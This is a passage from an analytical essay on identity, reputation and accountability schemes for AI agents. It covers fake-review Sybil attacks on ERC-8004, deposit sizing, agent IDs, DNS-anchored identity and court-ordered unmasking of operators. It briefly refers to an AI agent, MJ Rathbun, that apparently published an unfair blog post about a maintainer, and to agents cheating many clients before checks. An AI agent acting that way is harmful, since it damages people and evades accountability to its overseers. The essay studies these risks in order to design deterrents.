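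Suppose that ten real clients give a dishonest agent an average score of 20. If the owner adds k fake reviews with scores of 100, the average becomes

(10 × 20 + 100k) / (10 + k)

which reaches 90 when k = 70. The owner can create the 70 accounts in minutes. A review can include proof that the client paid, but an owner who pays themselves gets the money back, less the fees.

Ethereum's text therefore recommends counting only reviews from trusted reviewers. That should work for a company that knows some of the agent's other clients. Everyone else still has to decide which reviewers are real and independent, which was the original problem. Douceur found the same weakness in systems where existing identities vouch for new ones.

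The blockchain keeps bad reviews permanently, but they are attached to a token number that the owner can abandon. An owner who doesn't want to start again without any reviews can buy a token with a good record. Its reviews then describe the work of the previous owner's agent, which may have used a different model.

### Why newcomers have to pay

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, using the term "cheap pseudonyms" for names that are easy to replace. If a new name is free, a cheat can use it to replace one with a bad reputation. A marketplace then can't tell whether an agent with no history is an honest beginner or a returning cheat.

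If a marketplace treats newcomers as well as agents with good records, an agent with a bad reputation can escape it by starting again under a new identity. To prevent this, the marketplace has to treat all newcomers worse or charge them to enter.

Suppose an agent can gain $50 by cheating a client, and the marketplace always finds out afterwards. The marketplace pays beginners $5 less per job for their first 11 jobs. A cheat who starts again under a new name loses $55, which is more than the cheating gained. An honest beginner also loses $55, but only once.

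Names that are hard to replace reduce this burden. If each person could have only one identity for life, the marketplace could give newcomers the benefit of the doubt, because an agent with no bad reviews couldn't have earned any under an earlier name. But mistakes would also be permanent, so a student whose first agent botched 20 orders would still have that record at 40.

### How large a deposit would have to be

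A deposit makes new names expensive but returns the money to people who behave. Suppose that an agent's owner pledges an amount D and loses it if the marketplace catches the agent cheating. Cheating gains G, and the marketplace detects it with probability p. The average profit from cheating is

G − pD

so cheating loses money on average only if pD > G, or

D > G / p

If the gain from cheating, G, is $50 and the marketplace catches one cheat in ten, the deposit has to be more than $500 to make cheating unprofitable. With a $600 deposit, a cheat gains $50 but loses an average of $60.

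A non-refundable entry fee would have to be as large as a deposit, because a cheat who continues until caught makes an average of $500 per name, and the fee for each name has to exceed that. Honest owners get a deposit back, but they would lose the whole fee.

These calculations assume that the marketplace checks each job before the agent starts the next one. But an AI agent works quickly and might cheat 100 clients in an afternoon before anyone checks. For that case, the table assumes that the marketplace has the same independent chance of detecting each cheat.

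| Chance of detecting each cheat | Minimum deposit, one $50 cheat | Minimum deposit, 100 cheats before any check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | $5,000 |
| 10% | $500 | about $5,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | about $7,900 |

Better detection helps a lot when an agent can cheat only once, but hardly at all when it can cheat 100 times before the first check. The marketplace would do better to limit how much business a new agent can do before that check. If the agent can take only one $50 job at a time and has a 10% chance of being caught, a $500 deposit is about enough to deter cheating.

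Even $500 is a burden for some honest owners. A student who borrows it on a credit card at 20% pays $100 a year in interest, and she may lose the deposit if the marketplace wrongly decides that her agent cheated. The developer whose agent compares prices at 5,000 shops would need $2.5 million if every shop asked for its own deposit. The shops could share one deposit, but then a dishonest agent could cheat all 5,000 and forfeit only $500.

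Deposits also work poorly against people who want many identities but don't need to break any enforceable rule. Someone could pledge $500 for each of 1,000 invented agents, have them praise a product for a month, and then get the $500,000 back. At 6% annual interest, tying up the money would cost about $2,500. A government that spreads propaganda may not mind losing the deposits.

Someone also has to decide whether the agent cheated. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8004*, developers from the AgentChain project describe a way to do this for computing jobs. The worker pledges collateral and returns a result, which anyone watching can dispute. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which takes 11 rounds if the calculation has four billion steps. The system checks that step, and the loser forfeits their money.

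This is a clever way to settle whether a calculation is correct, but it couldn't have settled whether Rathbun's blog post treated Shambaugh unfairly. A human judge has to decide that kind of dispute, and owners have to trust the judge with their deposits.

### IDs that lead to a responsible company

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and letting people who deal with it look up information about it. This might include its safety certifications, whom to investigate after an incident, or whom to contact to shut it down. They are less concerned with making identities scarce. They consider IDs most useful where a system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

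Under this scheme, 100 copies of an agent could have 100 IDs that all lead to the same company. In some respects, this suits software better than Drake's single lasting identity. For example, a maintainer who has accepted 20 patches from one agent could learn that a different model wrote the 21st.

The reliability of the information depends on who supplies it. An established AI company has little to gain from lying about its name. Rathbun's operator, who ran the agent privately and wanted to stay anonymous, could have left the ID out or filled it with made-up details.

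*DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) proposes using the domain name system to bind each agent to "an accountable entity". Ihsanullah works for Identity Digital, which runs domain registries and would presumably benefit from its adoption. A domain's owner may be a company that exists only on paper, as 80 of the 2013 ring's companies did, so someone has to check that the company is real and that the people behind it can be found.

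If victims can sue the company behind an agent, legal liability can deter harm in much the same way as a deposit. A company that expects to pay damages L with probability p has a reason to prevent any harm from which it gains less than pL. Honest newcomers benefit because they don't have to pay anything in advance. But p depends on the victim finding the company, affording a lawyer and winning. L can't exceed what the company owns, so a fraudster would run the agent through a company with $100 in the bank. A deposit or compulsory insurance would still be useful in that case.

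If MJ Rathbun had been registered under each of these schemes, Shambaugh's position would have varied considerably:

| Scheme | What Shambaugh would have learned | What the operator would need to return after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Drake's register, with hardware | A permanent identifier for the agent | Another device |
| AgentKit | An anonymous identifier for the owner | Another person to register the agent |
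| ERC-8004 | A number and a wallet address | A transaction fee |
| Deposit | Nothing about the owner, though he might have received some of the money | Another deposit |
| ID with a verified legal name | Whom to contact or sue | Another person or company to take responsibility |

### Disclosure under a court order

A public legal name would help Shambaugh most, but it would also expose people with good reasons to use a pseudonym. A woman looking for a refuge from a violent husband, for example, would have to do without an agent or risk discovery.

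Permanent pseudonyms only partly protect the privacy of the people behind an agent. Drake describes the register's identifier as "intentionally a strong correlator" for the agent and warns that it can indirectly expose information about those people. If an agent books a clinic appointment on Monday and a train to a small town on Tuesday, someone who sees both records may be able to guess whose agent it is.

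An intermediate solution would keep the name secret unless a court orders its release:

1. The owner proves their identity to a custodian, which might be a bank, a registrar or a charity.
2. The custodian gives the agent a credential with a different pseudonym for each website.
3. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the pseudonym and the evidence to a court.
4. The custodian tells the owner about the request, so that the owner can object.
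5. If the judge finds the case strong enough, the custodian releases the name to the victim's lawyers.

The columnist who writes under a false name already has roughly this arrangement with an editor. Drake's system could also allow it, because registrars may hold operators' details outside the central register.

The custodian's database would attract thieves, and losing it would do much more damage than losing a list of anonymous identifiers. Splitting each name between two custodians would help if they don't share a weakness. Neither arrangement protects a dissident whose government controls the courts. She would need a custodian in another country whose courts were willing to refuse her government's request.

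The procedure is also slow and expensive. It may be worthwhile for someone an agent has defamed, but not for a shop that has lost a $130 pair of boots. For small losses, websites would still need deposits or limits on what new agents can do. Rich people and companies could misuse the procedure to unmask critics, so a judge should ask for evidence of actual harm before releasing a name.

A fraudster could get around the custodian by paying somebody else to register. The court would then identify, for example, a student who was paid $50 to register and has never met the person who ran the agent. Because she is a real person, the court could at least ask her who paid her.
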